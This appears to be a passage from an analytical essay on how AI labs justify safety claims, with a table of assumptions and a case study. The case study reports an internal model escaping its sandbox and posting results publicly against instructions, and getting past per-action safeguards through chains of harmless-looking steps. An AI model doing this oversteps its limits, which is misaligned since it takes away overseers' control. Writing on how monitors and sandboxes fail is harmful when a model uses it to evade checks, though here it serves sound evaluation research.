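| Testers got close to the best that anyone could get from the model | OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, in rating GPT-6.2 Sol below High for self-improvement | Five tests of research skills | A skilled user gets much better results with other instructions or tools |
| A model that resembles an earlier one in capability and test results is about as safe | Anthropic, for Opus 5 | The assessment of Fable 5, and tests that showed no new concerns | Opus 5 causes serious harm in situations where Fable 5 behaves well |
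| Alignment tests measure a new model as well as the old one | OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, for GPT-6.2 | Scores on one test agreed with the ranking of models in real use | Models with equal scores misbehave at very different rates in use |
| Behavior in small training runs predicts behavior in a large one | OpenAI, in August 2026 | Evaluations during the smaller runs | A behavior appears for the first time at full scale |
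| A sandbox that holds today's strongest models will hold the next one | OpenAI, during training | Repeated attempts by its strongest models to break out | The next model gets out |
| Monitors can detect a model's reasoning about subversion | OpenAI, with Apollo to assess the claim | Measurements during training and before deployment | Investigators find subversion that left no trace in the model's reasoning |

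### A projection that failed

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which several of these assumptions failed at once. Employees had begun using, under monitoring, an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access.

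In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, taking about an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox and then posting the results publicly. Earlier models in the same position had given up.

Those earlier models would have passed a test of whether a model stays inside its sandbox. An evaluator could have concluded that they respected the restriction, when they may only have lacked the persistence to get past it. A test of whether a model is willing to do something forbidden is informative only if the model is able to do it. A pass would have been evidence of inability rather than restraint, and would have stopped being useful once a more capable model arrived.

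Test length matters too. Suppose a persistent model finds a way around a barrier after an hour on average, with the same chance in every minute. It would get through in about 15% of ten-minute tests, but almost certainly in a ten-hour task. A safeguard that checked one action at a time also failed on long tasks, because the model could reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

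OpenAI responded by building new tests from the failures, training the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and adding a monitor that follows its work from start to finish. It then replayed a few of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and several weeks later reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

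This is a reasonable way to repair known failures, and OpenAI found that models that improved on tests built from real incidents also behaved more safely in use. But the replay used only tasks that had already gone wrong, so it couldn't show how often the model would fail in new ways. The clean record since then covers a few weeks of limited use by employees, with the safeguards in place.

It also doesn't cover evaluations, such as the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face that July. In November OpenAI wrote that the break-in showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools.
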